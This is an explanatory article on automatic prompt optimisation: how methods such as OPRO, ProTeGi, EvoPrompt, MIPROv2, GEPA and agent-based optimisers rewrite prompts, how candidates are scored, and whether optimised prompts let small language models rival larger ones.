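# Prompt Optimisation as a Substitute for Model Scale

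## Prompts, success criteria and model scale

Prompt optimisation improves a language model's results by rewriting the text given to it, without changing the model. A program tries several versions of the instructions, scores each one with an automatic test, keeps the better ones and repeats the process from those. Developers mostly use it to get better results from a model they have already chosen. Some also hope to avoid paying for a larger model by finding prompts that let a small, cheap one perform as well, which would make prompt optimisation a partial substitute for model scale.

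### Language models, weights and wording

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage; the software picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the passage and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The prompt is the instructions, and sometimes worked examples, that a developer or user gives the model before or with each input. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) write the full text as a sum, $P(x) = I + E + x$, where $I$ is the instructions, $E$ the optional examples and $x$ the query, which changes with every use. Prompt optimisation rewrites $I$ and $E$ but leaves $x$ unchanged. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the weights through further training, either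 on examples or by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward).

Changing a prompt's wording can substantially change a model's accuracy, even when its weights stay the same. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts for GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The first prompt, which tells the model to break the problem into logical steps and put the final answer between two markers, scored 37.6%. The second, which describes the problem as one that takes several steps and asks for the same markers, scored 53.8%.

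Part of the explanation is that many prompts leave out something the model needs. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that spelled out the task and the permitted answers, on ten models of 3 to 13 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points among the bare prompts and by only 2 or 3 points among the explicit ones. Bare prompts also produced answers that the scoring program could not read. For example, a model given a film review and no instruction may continue the review without writing "positive" or "negative", the words the program searches for. However, explicit prompts did worse than bare ones for every model when sorting one set of news articles by topic, at least when the experimenters read the answer from the model's probabilities.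 Adding two worked examples per label was the most reliable remedy.

These are small models, and stronger ones need less guidance. But according to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools, though they depend less on carefully chosen examples.

### The optimisation problem

Before a program can search for a better prompt, it needs a success criterion, an automatic rule that turns an output into a score. For a sum or a label, the rule can be an exact match with the known answer. For code, it can be the share of tests that pass. Where no such check exists, developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Many criteria are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. For example, a support team may count closed tickets because it cannot measure customer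 satisfaction.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper that introduced a prompt optimiser of the same name, state the problem formally. For a system with a single prompt it comes to this:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\pi,\theta),\,m)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\text{rollouts} \le B$$

Here $\pi$ is the prompt and $\theta$ the weights. $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of tasks, roughly the inputs that the system will meet in use. Each example drawn from it has an input $x$ and marking information $m$, such as the right answer or a set of code tests. $\Phi(x;\pi,\theta)$ is the model's output, which the success criterion $\mu$ scores from 0 to 1. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the whole distribution, and $\pi^*$ is the prompt with the highest expected score. A rollout is one run of the model on one example,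 together with its score, and $B$ is the maximum number of rollouts the developer can run. The paper's formula also maximises over $\theta$ so that it covers reinforcement learning, whereas prompt optimisers keep $\theta$ frozen.

The budget matters because there is no formula for a prompt's expected score. Developers can only learn it by running the prompt, and any text could be a prompt. They also can't observe $\mathcal{T}$ directly. They have examples from it, which they divide into a training set to learn from, a validation set to choose between prompts, and a test set to measure the final result once. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of this process. The experimenters split 100, 200 or 300 examples evenly between training and validation. They ran a starting prompt on the training half, collected the wrong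 answers, had a model use them to write revised prompts, and picked the revision with the best validation score. They did this for at most three rounds, and used the test set only after the last one.

That procedure uses language models in two roles. The task model performs the task, using the prompt that is being improved. The optimiser model reads the results and writes new prompts. Zehle and colleagues call the optimiser model a "meta-LLM", while Agrawal and colleagues call it a reflection model. One model can fill both roles, though developers often use a stronger model as the optimiser.

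### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages into billing, technical and cancellation. Staff have labelled sixty of them, and the company puts twenty in each of the three sets. The numbers that follow are invented.

The search starts from the seed prompt "Classify the message as billing, technical or cancellation." The success criterion is exact match, so an output scores 1 if it is only the right label and 0 otherwise. The task model labels 14 of the 20 training messages correctly, a score of 0.70. Four of the six errors are on messages like "You charged me twice, please close my account", which staff labelled cancellation and the model labelled billing. In the other two, the model chose the right label but put it in a sentence, so the output scored 0.

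The optimiser model now receives the seed prompt, the six failures and a note on each saying what went wrong. Notes like these, which accompany a score and explain it, are called textual feedback. The optimiser then writes a candidate, meaning any prompt variant under test. This candidate keeps the original sentence and adds two more: "If the customer wants to cancel, answer cancellation, whatever the reason. Reply with the label only."

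The candidate prompt corrects five of the six errors on the same twenty messages. It also misclassifies "Please cancel the second payment", a billing matter that was previously classified correctly. The new score is 14 + 5 − 1 = 18, or 0.90. This overestimates the candidate's accuracy, because the optimiser model had seen those errors when it wrote the prompt. On the validation set, the seed prompt gets 13 right and the candidate gets 16, so the company keeps the candidate. The candidate gets 15 right on the test set, so the score to report is 0.75.

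With only twenty messages, a prompt that is right 75% of the time in the long run will score 17 or better by luck more than one time in five. If the company had tried ten candidates and kept the one with the highest validation score, part of the winner's lead would have been selection noise, the apparent gain from picking the luckiest of several candidates on a small validation set.

Real optimised prompts are much longer than this one. Agrawal and colleagues give the full seed prompt for a system that searches documents in two stages as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimised version fills most of a page. It contains instructions to use the second search to look for whatever the first one missed, not merely to rephrase the question, and an example about looking up the population of Madeira when the first search has found only a single parish.

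### What "scale" means

People compare models by size in at least three ways, and the three do not always agree.

The most literal measure of model scale is the number of weights, or parameters. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call models with fewer than 13 billion parameters lightweight, and models from 70 billion parameters up to the size of GPT-4 large-scale. Parameter counts are easy to compare when developers publish the weights, but customers never learn the counts for most commercial models.

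Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was a fair guide to ability for years but has become a worse one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which reach the same capability with less compute (Epoch AI, *the least understood driver of ai progress*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan's figures also separate pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good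 at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

Another measure is price, which is the one customers see. Companies sell models in tiers and charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. Anthropic's current range shows how far apart the tiers can be. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the top rate, and Anthropic's price list gives the two middle ones. The bottom row applies the 90% cut reported in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) to Haiku 4.5's prices of $1 for input and $5 for output.

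| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

A higher price may therefore reflect a larger training run, more parameters, a longer course of reinforcement learning, or simply what customers will pay. Prices also change without warning, and the price of the smallest tier fell by a factor of ten in a single release. When an experiment shows a "small" model matching a "large" one, it is worth checking which of the three measures the experimenters meant.

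### Headroom and the like-for-like gap

Whether a prompt can replace scale depends on a comparison that is easy to get wrong. Write $S(M,\pi)$ for the expected score of model $M$ with prompt $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ for the seed prompt. A model's headroom is the most its score could rise if only its prompt changed:

$$H(M) = \max_{\pi} S(M,\pi) - S(M,\pi_0)$$

Now take a small model and a large one, and let $G_0$ be the large model's lead when both use the seed prompt. The optimised small model beats the unoptimised large one whenever $H(\text{small}) > G_0$. But the large model has headroom too. The like-for-like gap, the difference between the two when both have had their prompts optimised, is

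$$G^* = G_0 + H(\text{large}) - H(\text{small})$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.70 and a large one 0.82, and prompt optimisation can add 0.15 to the small model's score. The small model then reaches 0.85, above the large model's starting score. If optimisation can add 0.10 to the large model's score, the large model reaches 0.92 and the gap between them shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07. If it can add 0.17, the large model reaches 0.99 and the gap grows to 0.14. Comparing the optimised small model with the unoptimised large one gives the same result in both cases.

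The algebra doesn't settle which model has more headroom. A model with a lower starting score has more room to improve before reaching the maximum of 1, which favours the small one. Sadjoli and colleagues saw this limit in a company data set much like the example above, where models sorted requests to a digital assistant into three categories. The models already did this well, and optimisation barely changed their scores. Small models may benefit less, though, because optimised prompts tend to be long, and Zhu and colleagues found that wordy, instruction-heavy prompts can overwhelm lightweight models. Measured gains also usually understate headroom, because the prompt an optimiser finds is good but not guaranteed to be the best.

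Ordinary benchmarks do not help much here because most give every model the same fixed prompt, which measures $G_0$. Sadjoli and colleagues object that businesses tune the prompt to the model they use, so a fair test should also tune it for each model before ranking them.

### Why users want a substitute

The obvious reason is to save money. Suppose the company in the example sorts a million messages a month, with 400 input tokens and 5 output tokens each. At the rates above, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $3,400 a month and Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost $42.50. The company pays for optimisation once or occasionally, and saves the difference every month if the small model is good enough.

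Small models also tend to answer faster, because fewer weights generally mean less arithmetic per token, and they run on modest hardware. At the common two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop graphics card can hold. A model with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes and usually needs several server cards. A hospital or law firm that cannot send its documents to an outside company may have to use a model that fits on its own hardware. Zhu and colleagues give privacy and local deployment as reasons for working with lightweight models.

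The last reason is access. Agrawal and colleagues point out that many developers cannot fine-tune the largest or best models because the owners keep the weights, and that reinforcement learning typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts even where it is possible. That leaves the prompt as the only part of the system developers can change. The like-for-like gap matters because this argument also applies to users of large models, and anyone who can optimise the prompt of a cheap model can usually do the same for an expensive one.

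### A short history

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) was an early method of automatic prompt search for large language models. A model generates candidate instructions from examples of a task, and the program keeps those that score best. In OPRO (2023), the optimiser model sees earlier prompts with their scores and proposes a better one. In ProTeGi (2023), a model criticises a prompt's mistakes and then edits the prompt to fix them. Evolutionary methods such as EvoPrompt (2023) create new prompts by combining and mutating old ones. DSPy, a framework for building software from language-model calls, extended the search to whole pipelines of prompts, and its optimiser MIPROv2 (2024) chooses instructions and worked examples together. TextGrad (2024) uses written criticism to improve any text in a system, including code. GEPA (2025) combines evolution with textual feedback drawn from full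 records of what the task model did, and is now available in DSPy alongside MIPROv2.

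## How an optimiser writes new prompts

Every prompt optimiser uses a language model to write new candidate prompts, and the methods differ mostly in what that model reads first. Some show it only examples of the task. Others add the scores of earlier prompts, a written account of the errors, or a full record of what the task model did. This matters for the customer messages in the previous section, where anyone who reads the cancellations that the task model labelled as billing can write the missing rule, but nobody could work it out from a score of 0.70.

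### Examples and scores

APE gives the optimiser model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks for an instruction that would produce those outputs from the inputs. The model writes many instructions, and APE scores each on labelled examples and keeps the highest scorer. An iterative version also asks for rewordings of the best few and scores those. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu et al., 2026) describes APE as a "generate-then-select pipeline". In basic APE, the model isn't given the scores, so it cannot use them to improve later instructions.

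In OPRO, the optimiser model reads a list of earlier prompts with their scores and a few examples of the task, then writes new prompts intended to score higher. OPRO scores these and adds them to the list for the next round. If "Classify the message" scored 0.70 and "Classify the message by what the customer wants done" scored 0.80, the model can write more prompts like the second, but it still has to guess why that one did better.

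*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced OPRO, also tried the method on mathematical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Large problems were too long for a model to process at once. On some problems, the score changed so irregularly from one attempt to the next that the search got stuck halfway. Irregular scores probably hinder prompt optimisation too, since similar wordings can score very differently.

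### Written criticism

ProTeGi gives the optimiser model the current prompt along with a batch of examples that the task model got wrong. The optimiser model first writes a criticism of the prompt, for instance that it gives no rule for messages that mention both a charge and a cancellation. A second call edits the prompt to address the criticism, and further calls reword the result to produce several candidates.

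In ProTeGi, the criticism is called a gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient is a set of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and the training program uses it to adjust the weights and reduce the error. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the criticism indicates how to change the prompt instead. The analogy is loose, because a program computes a numerical gradient exactly from the error, whereas the criticism is a model's guess about the cause.

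TextGrad extends the idea to systems with several steps. The developer describes the system as a graph, in which each step feeds the next. The optimiser model criticises the final output, then works backwards through the graph, using each criticism to criticise the step before, and rewrites the prompts based on this feedback. This takes a model call at every step of the graph. Trace, a similar framework, records how the steps depend on one another and gives the optimiser model this record with the feedback.

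A criticism can also lead a model to rewrite parts of the prompt that were working. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) reduces this risk by dividing the prompt into fixed sections and having a critic model improve each one separately. In tests with small open models, it beat TextGrad and an untuned prompt with the same sections on both benchmarks.

### Mutation and crossover

EvoPrompt is modelled on biological evolution. It starts by scoring a population of prompts. In each generation it picks parents and asks the optimiser model to combine parts of both (crossover), then change some of the wording (mutation). The best scorers form the new population. If one parent contains the rule about cancellations and another the instruction to reply with the label only, their child could have both.

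PromptBreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the optimiser model how to mutate a prompt. An instruction such as "make it more specific" survives if it keeps producing good prompts.

The optimiser model in EvoPrompt produces plausible prompt variations without access to the task model's errors, and scoring removes the bad ones. It therefore needs many candidates to find a rule that someone reading the errors could write immediately.

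### Instructions and worked examples together

MIPROv2 gets worked examples by running the system on training inputs and keeping complete runs that ended in the right answer, including the reasoning. Developers call this bootstrapping. The optimiser model separately proposes a set of instructions. MIPROv2 then has to find the best pairing of instructions and examples for each module (one model call with its own prompt).

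Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 sets of instructions and 18 sets of examples, which makes 324 pairings per module and about 11 billion combinations for a system with four modules. That is too many to test, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation. It starts by treating all the options as equally promising, tests some combinations, updates its estimate of which options tend to go with high scores, and uses that estimate to choose the next combinations. MIPROv2 writes most of the instructions and examples at the start, and the rest of the search chooses among them.

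### GEPA's reflection step

GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, which at first contains only the seed prompts. It repeats these steps until it has used up its rollouts:

1. It chooses a parent from the pool. It prefers candidates that lead on particular examples to the one with the best average, a rule called Pareto selection that the next section explains.
2. It chooses one module to improve, taking the modules in turn.
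3. It runs the parent on three training examples and records the trace, meaning the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
4. A feedback function, which the developer writes, returns a score for each run and textual feedback explaining it.
5. The optimiser model reads the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt for that module.
6. GEPA runs the changed system on the same three examples. If the average score rises, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.

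At the end it returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

In the fifth step, reflection, the optimiser model follows short standing instructions to infer the task from the examples and put any general strategy that worked into the new prompt. The instructions also require it to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". The stated reason is that the task model may not have this information later. This is why GEPA's prompts contain so many specific details.

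One prompt in the paper's appendix grew in this way on PUPA, a benchmark in which a trusted model removes private details from a user's request before passing it to an outside model. The seed prompt scored 82.26, and the first rewrite, which had a page of general rules, scored 90.99. Later versions added rules about course codes, client names and fictional characters, and reached 94.44 and then 94.67. One version also lists a person's name, a place and a system name as things to replace, apparently copied from the training messages. A developer who uses real customer data should therefore check the optimised prompt for private details.

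GEPA can also merge two candidates without a model writing anything. For example, one candidate may have improved the module that writes search queries, and the other the module that writes the final answer. The two must share an ancestor, neither may descend from the other, and neither may score below that ancestor. The merged candidate takes each module from whichever candidate changed it since the common ancestor. If both changed the same module, it takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate.

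Merging raised GEPA's average gain on GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, from 12.19 points to 13.33. On Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, it lowered the gain from 9.62 to 7.17. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, since they used the same settings for both models and merging only helps once the lineages contain different lessons.

### From one line to a page of rules

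The previous section quoted GEPA's one-line seed prompt for a system that searches documents twice to answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system uses the question itself as the first search query, and one module summarises the results. A second module writes the next query, a third summarises the new results, and a fourth answers the question. The second module's seed prompt lists its inputs and output but doesn't include the fact that a search has already taken place.

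At each stage, the textual feedback for this task lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found. The optimised prompt has a section headed "Key Observations from Examples and Feedback". Readers can infer which failure each rule addresses from this section and the form of the feedback.

| Likely failure in the runs | Rule in the optimised prompt |
|---|---|
| The module treats its query as a fresh search | Explains that the question was the first query, and that the new one must find documents the first search missed |
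| The query rewords the question, so the search returns the same documents | Do not paraphrase the question or repeat facts from the summary |
| The summary gives the population of a small parish, but the question asks about the wider region | Search for the wider region |
| The summary covers a song, but the question asks which album it came from | Search for documents about the album |
| The query drops details of the question and becomes too broad | Keep the key context from the question, but shift the focus to what is missing |
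| The output contains more than a query | Produce only the query, as a short question or phrase |

The rules about regions and albums each come from a single case. The optimiser model generalised these cases into the advice to look for connected or higher-level topics. It would be hard to reach that advice from scores alone, because a query about the parish and a paraphrase of the question both score badly.

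The new prompt for the module that writes the answer asks for only the nickname when the question asks for one, and for "yes" or "no" without a sentence around it. These rules probably address the same kind of failure as the customer message whose correct label was hidden in a sentence. The prompt also includes three questions with their correct answers. The second summarising module still has its seed prompt in the winning candidate.

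MIPROv2's prompt for the query module instead has a paragraph of general advice to think step by step about how the summary relates to the question, followed by up to four worked examples. In one example, the summary names a footballer's club but not its division, and the query asks which division the club plays in. The task model has to infer from this example the rule that GEPA's prompt states explicitly.

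### Gains on GPT-4.1 mini

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as both task model and optimiser model. Besides HotpotQA and PUPA, they used HoVer (checking claims that need several searches), IFBench (following exact instructions about the output), and two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math. The seed prompts averaged 53.03%. The right-hand column below gives the average gain without HotpotQA, recalculated from the paper's scores.

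| Method | Average gain, six benchmarks | Average gain without HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | +3.27 | −0.56 |
| MIPROv2 | +5.64 | +2.76 |
| TextGrad | +6.11 | +2.46 |
| GEPA | +12.19 | +8.42 |

Most of the gain for every method except GEPA came from HotpotQA, where the seed prompts left out so much that almost any sensible rewrite helped. On the other five benchmarks, Trace did slightly worse than no optimisation, and GEPA's lead over the other methods was proportionally larger.

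The comparison was fair in several respects. Every method had about the same number of rollouts, and Trace and TextGrad received the same success criteria and feedback functions as GEPA. But only GEPA could use feedback on a particular module. GEPA's inventors also ran the test themselves, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Dumitrescu and colleagues rescored the published prompts five times each. On IFBench, where GEPA had led MIPROv2 by 3.6 points, MIPROv2 now scored 51.6% and GEPA 50.8%, with overlapping margins of error.

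Averages also hide how much the effect of a prompt edit varies between types of task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed the edits optimisers make and found that the same kind of edit can be associated with higher scores on one type of task and lower scores on another. Two optimisers with similar average gains may therefore be making quite different changes.

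### What textual feedback adds

When a success criterion returns only right or wrong, each rollout gives the optimiser at most one bit of information. The scoring program often has much more and discards it. A program that tests code receives the compiler's error message before it returns 0, and a program that checks instructions can identify which one the output broke. GEPA's feedback function returns these details as text. On IFBench it lists the constraints that the output met and those it failed, while on PUPA it only splits the total into scores for quality and leaked information. Where people have graded outputs and explained their grades, the explanations can also serve as feedback.

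Feedback can also bring in knowledge that neither model has. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on programs for a type of AMD processor. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts per program and saw the error messages, and its programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity, a measure of how well code exploits the hardware. Letting it look things up in the technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. GEPA reached 30.52%, with a feedback function that used each error message to find the relevant passage of the manual. GEPA was deliberately tested on the same tasks it had optimised on, so the result doesn't show how well its prompts would work on new programs.

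Dumitrescu and colleagues tested this more directly by removing information from their own optimiser and measuring how much worse it performed. GPT-4.1 mini was always the task model. The table gives its HotpotQA scores with prompts written by two different models.

| What the optimiser model could see | GPT-4.1 mini writes | GPT-5 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: inputs, traces, scores and feedback | 68.5 | 68.2 |
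| Score and feedback for each example, but no inputs or traces | 36.1 | 66.6 |
| Overall score only | 39.3 | 66.8 |

With only the overall score, GPT-4.1 mini never found a prompt better than the seed. Comments on each failure did not help either when it could not see the input and trace they referred to, so textual feedback seems useful mainly for explaining an error the optimiser can see. Having these details made much less difference on the other three benchmarks in the test, and no clear difference on IFBench.

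GPT-5 hardly needed the details. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that its training already covered this kind of task, because HotpotQA is public and was probably in the training data. Their tests on business tasks support this. Without the details, GPT-5 lost less than a point on database queries and product questions, which are both common kinds of task. On a task about scheduling meetings it lost 35 points, and its prompt scored 36.1%, below the seed prompt's 51.4%. Most developers care about their own tasks, which no model has been trained on, so they should expect to need the details.

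### Agents that run the whole search

In all the methods described so far, a fixed program decides which candidate to revise, how many examples to run and when to stop, and the model only writes. In 2026 several groups gave those decisions to the model. They used an agent, a model that repeatedly reasons, calls a software tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

Dumitrescu and colleagues at the automation company UiPath built an agent called ReAPO that optimises prompts. It can inspect the system, run it on the training set, read individual traces and edit prompts. Its instructions describe a routine of about five rounds. In each round the agent studies up to 15 of the worst results, groups the errors by cause, works out which module is responsible and revises the prompts. It keeps the revision if the training score doesn't drop, and normally reverts to the previous version if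 it does. The instructions also discourage it from copying training questions or answers into the prompt. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the prompts, ReAPO scored about the same as GEPA on most of the six benchmarks and worse on PUPA, and it used far fewer rollouts.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, give the agent even more freedom. Their system, ReASearch, has no prescribed rounds. The agent decides how many training examples to run and whether a candidate is worth testing on the validation set, where it sees only an overall score. It can write small programs to look for patterns in the errors, and more than 70% of its tool calls in prompt and program optimisation do this. It also records what worked, what failed and what to try next in a file called lessons.md. The agent needs this summary because a long search produces more text than the model can keep in view.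 In GEPA, the only such memory is the prompts themselves.

ReASearch beat GEPA on all four tasks tried, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and the same number of task-model calls. The largest difference was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where GPT-5 scored 35.56% with the original prompt, 42.22% with GEPA's and 53.33% with ReASearch's. On AIME, ReASearch led by 1.33 points, less than one question in a set of 30.

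The freedom has drawbacks. ReASearch's agent chooses the final prompt by weighing the whole history and may write a new one at that point, so it can return a prompt it never validated. Li and colleagues report that when there is little data, its choice sometimes beats the candidate with the best validation score. ReAPO follows a single line of revisions, so an early mistake can persist. On an insurance claims task, one revision told the system to reply in plain text when it should have used the tool for submitting answers. Every later version inherited the instruction, some runs ended without an answer that could be scored, and ReAPO finished 10 points behind GEPA. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, so it could have gone back and continued from another one.

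### Who should write the prompts

The developer also has to choose the optimiser model. The simplest choice is the task model itself, which needs no second supplier and can run on the same hardware. Older evidence was against this for small models. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) concluded that they have a limited ability to optimise their own prompts, which makes OPRO ineffective for them. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) found that OPRO's results varied greatly between models. With a larger model, OPRO produced big gains on two sets of questions about financial tables and reports, a small gain on a third task, and a smaller loss on a fourth than it had with a smaller model.

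*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results for small models. It used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights for every job in three optimisers, and average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell each time. The 3-billion model scored 63.7% without optimisation, 59.8% with EvoPrompt, 57.5% with OPRO and 48.8% with PromptWizard, which alternates between writing, criticising and combining instructions. The optimised prompts added 2,840 to 4,180 tokens to every query.

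These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Shim and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which makes small corrections to each query, and they limited how long the optimisers could search. They also cut off the task model's answers at 512 tokens, which would hurt any prompt that encourages long reasoning. On one benchmark, PromptWizard's prompt scored 32 points below the seed prompt, which should almost never happen if an optimiser also scores the seed prompt on a reasonable validation set.

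Newer small models do much better. Dumitrescu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, write its own prompts. Its score rose from 36.9% to about 57% on HoVer with both GEPA and ReAPO, and on HotpotQA from 60.2% to 69.7% with GEPA and 67.1% with ReAPO. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier found that the prompts Qwen3 8B wrote for itself with GEPA, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.00 points. That is more than GPT-4.1 mini gained from prompts it wrote for itself with TextGrad or MIPROv2. So the number of weights is a poor guide to whether a model can write prompts. The model's general ability and the information the method gives it seem to matter more.

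Once the task model is reasonably capable, using a stronger model to write its prompts adds little. Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* describes a test on extracting information from business documents, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the task model. Prompts written by Claude Sonnet 4, which was better at the task, raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 4.3 points, only 0.3 more than the prompts it wrote for itself. Databricks sells prompt optimisation, but it had no obvious reason to understate the benefit of a stronger optimiser.

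Dumitrescu and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5 as the prompt writer in ReAPO. The task model's score rose by 4.8 points on HoVer, 1.2 on IFBench and 0.2 on LiveBench-Math, and fell by 0.3 on HotpotQA. A stronger optimiser is still worth trying because it adds little to the cost of a run. GEPA calls the optimiser about once for every six rollouts on training examples, then runs each candidate that passes the first check on every validation example, often 300 of them.

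A strong optimiser can hurt results on particular tasks by writing prompts that are too complicated for the task model, but that isn't a reason to avoid strong optimisers in general. Zhu and colleagues tested this with FIPO, an optimiser with 70 billion weights trained on prompts that GPT-4 had improved. LLaMA3-8B did worse on two of five benchmarks with questions rewritten by FIPO than with questions it had rewritten itself, by 2.9 points on one set of science questions and 1.1 on school maths. But on average across the five benchmarks, all four small models tested did better with FIPO's rewrites than with their own.

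Zhu and colleagues also found that small models write better prompts when they get specific guidance. Earlier methods had vaguely asked them for a better prompt. The new instructions called for clear expectations, precise wording and a brief outline of the reasoning, while keeping everything in the original. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 examples of prompts improved this way worked better still. The fine-tuned model beat FIPO on average for all four small models, although it was a tenth of the size.

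For some small models, worked examples may improve a prompt more than instructions do. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested seven small models on sending questions to the right specialist system and rejecting those that fit none. Worked examples gave the best score for four of the seven, and GEPA's instructions for none. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote prompts for eight models using six optimisers, and the best optimiser also varied by model. For some pairings of model and optimiser, three separate runs all returned the original prompt.

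## How candidate prompts are scored and chosen

After the optimiser model writes a candidate prompt, a program compares its scores with those of other prompts and decides whether to keep it. The wrong prompt can win by luck, or because the success criterion or the examples were poorly chosen.

### Criteria a program can check

Exact match is the simplest criterion, but the answers need some preparation before they are compared. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimisers on two open models. For HotpotQA, its scoring program converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation and articles, so "The Beatles." matches "beatles". For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, it takes the model's last boxed answer, converts different ways of typing a fraction to one form, and accepts numbers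 that differ by less than a millionth. The program still marked some correct answers wrong, such as "106" where the expected answer was "106°".

F1 gives partial credit. For short text answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the right answer, and $R$ (recall) is the share of words in the right answer that the model included. Suppose the right answer is "8,211" and the model writes "8,211 at the 2010 census". After the program drops "the", the model's answer has four words and one of them is right, so $P = 0.25$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.4$. Exact match would give 0.

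Developers use the same formula to score labels, counting messages instead of words. For the label "cancellation", precision is the share of messages given that label that are real cancellations, and recall is the share of real cancellations that the model gave that label. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends turning a vague aim, such as classifying sentiment well, into a target like an F1 of at least 0.85 on 10,000 held-out Twitter posts.

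For code, the program runs unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and check the results. For agents, it can inspect what the agent changed. Anthropic, for example, defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight.

Constraint checkers test whether an output follows instructions about form, such as a word count or a list of forbidden words. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, passed an IFBench output only if it met every constraint. Their checker covered 32 of the 83 constraint types in IFBench and a related benchmark, so they used only examples with those types. They also checked for leaked private details on PUPA by searching the output for the exact strings that annotators had marked. This search is quick and gives the same result every time, but it misses details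 that the model has paraphrased.

Developers sometimes combine several checks into one number, which can hide the cause of a gain. Giummarra and colleagues' composite score gives 45% of the weight to quality, 20% to exact match, 20% to correct formatting and 15% to whether the call succeeded, so a prompt can raise it by fixing the format alone. *Claude’s new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic software that builds tests for an application. The software wrote a single pass-or-fail criterion covering four errors that a phone assistant might make when transferring a call. Ordinary code could have checked three of them, and only the fourth needed a model judge. Husain, who teaches courses on evaluating AI systems, would rather score one error at a time, which would also give an optimiser model clearer feedback.

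### Which examples are useful

Martin (2026) lists four properties of a good evaluation in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*. Martin works at Anthropic and wrote the post to introduce the software that Husain reviewed.

The examples used to score prompts should resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Developers often choose examples that are easy to collect or grade, and a prompt that does well on those may not help users.

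Stronger models should score higher on the examples used to compare prompts, and a given model should score higher when it thinks for longer. If they don't, some tasks are probably ambiguous or the grader is faulty. If a small and a large model already score the same on a set of examples, that set cannot be used to test whether a better prompt closes the gap between them.

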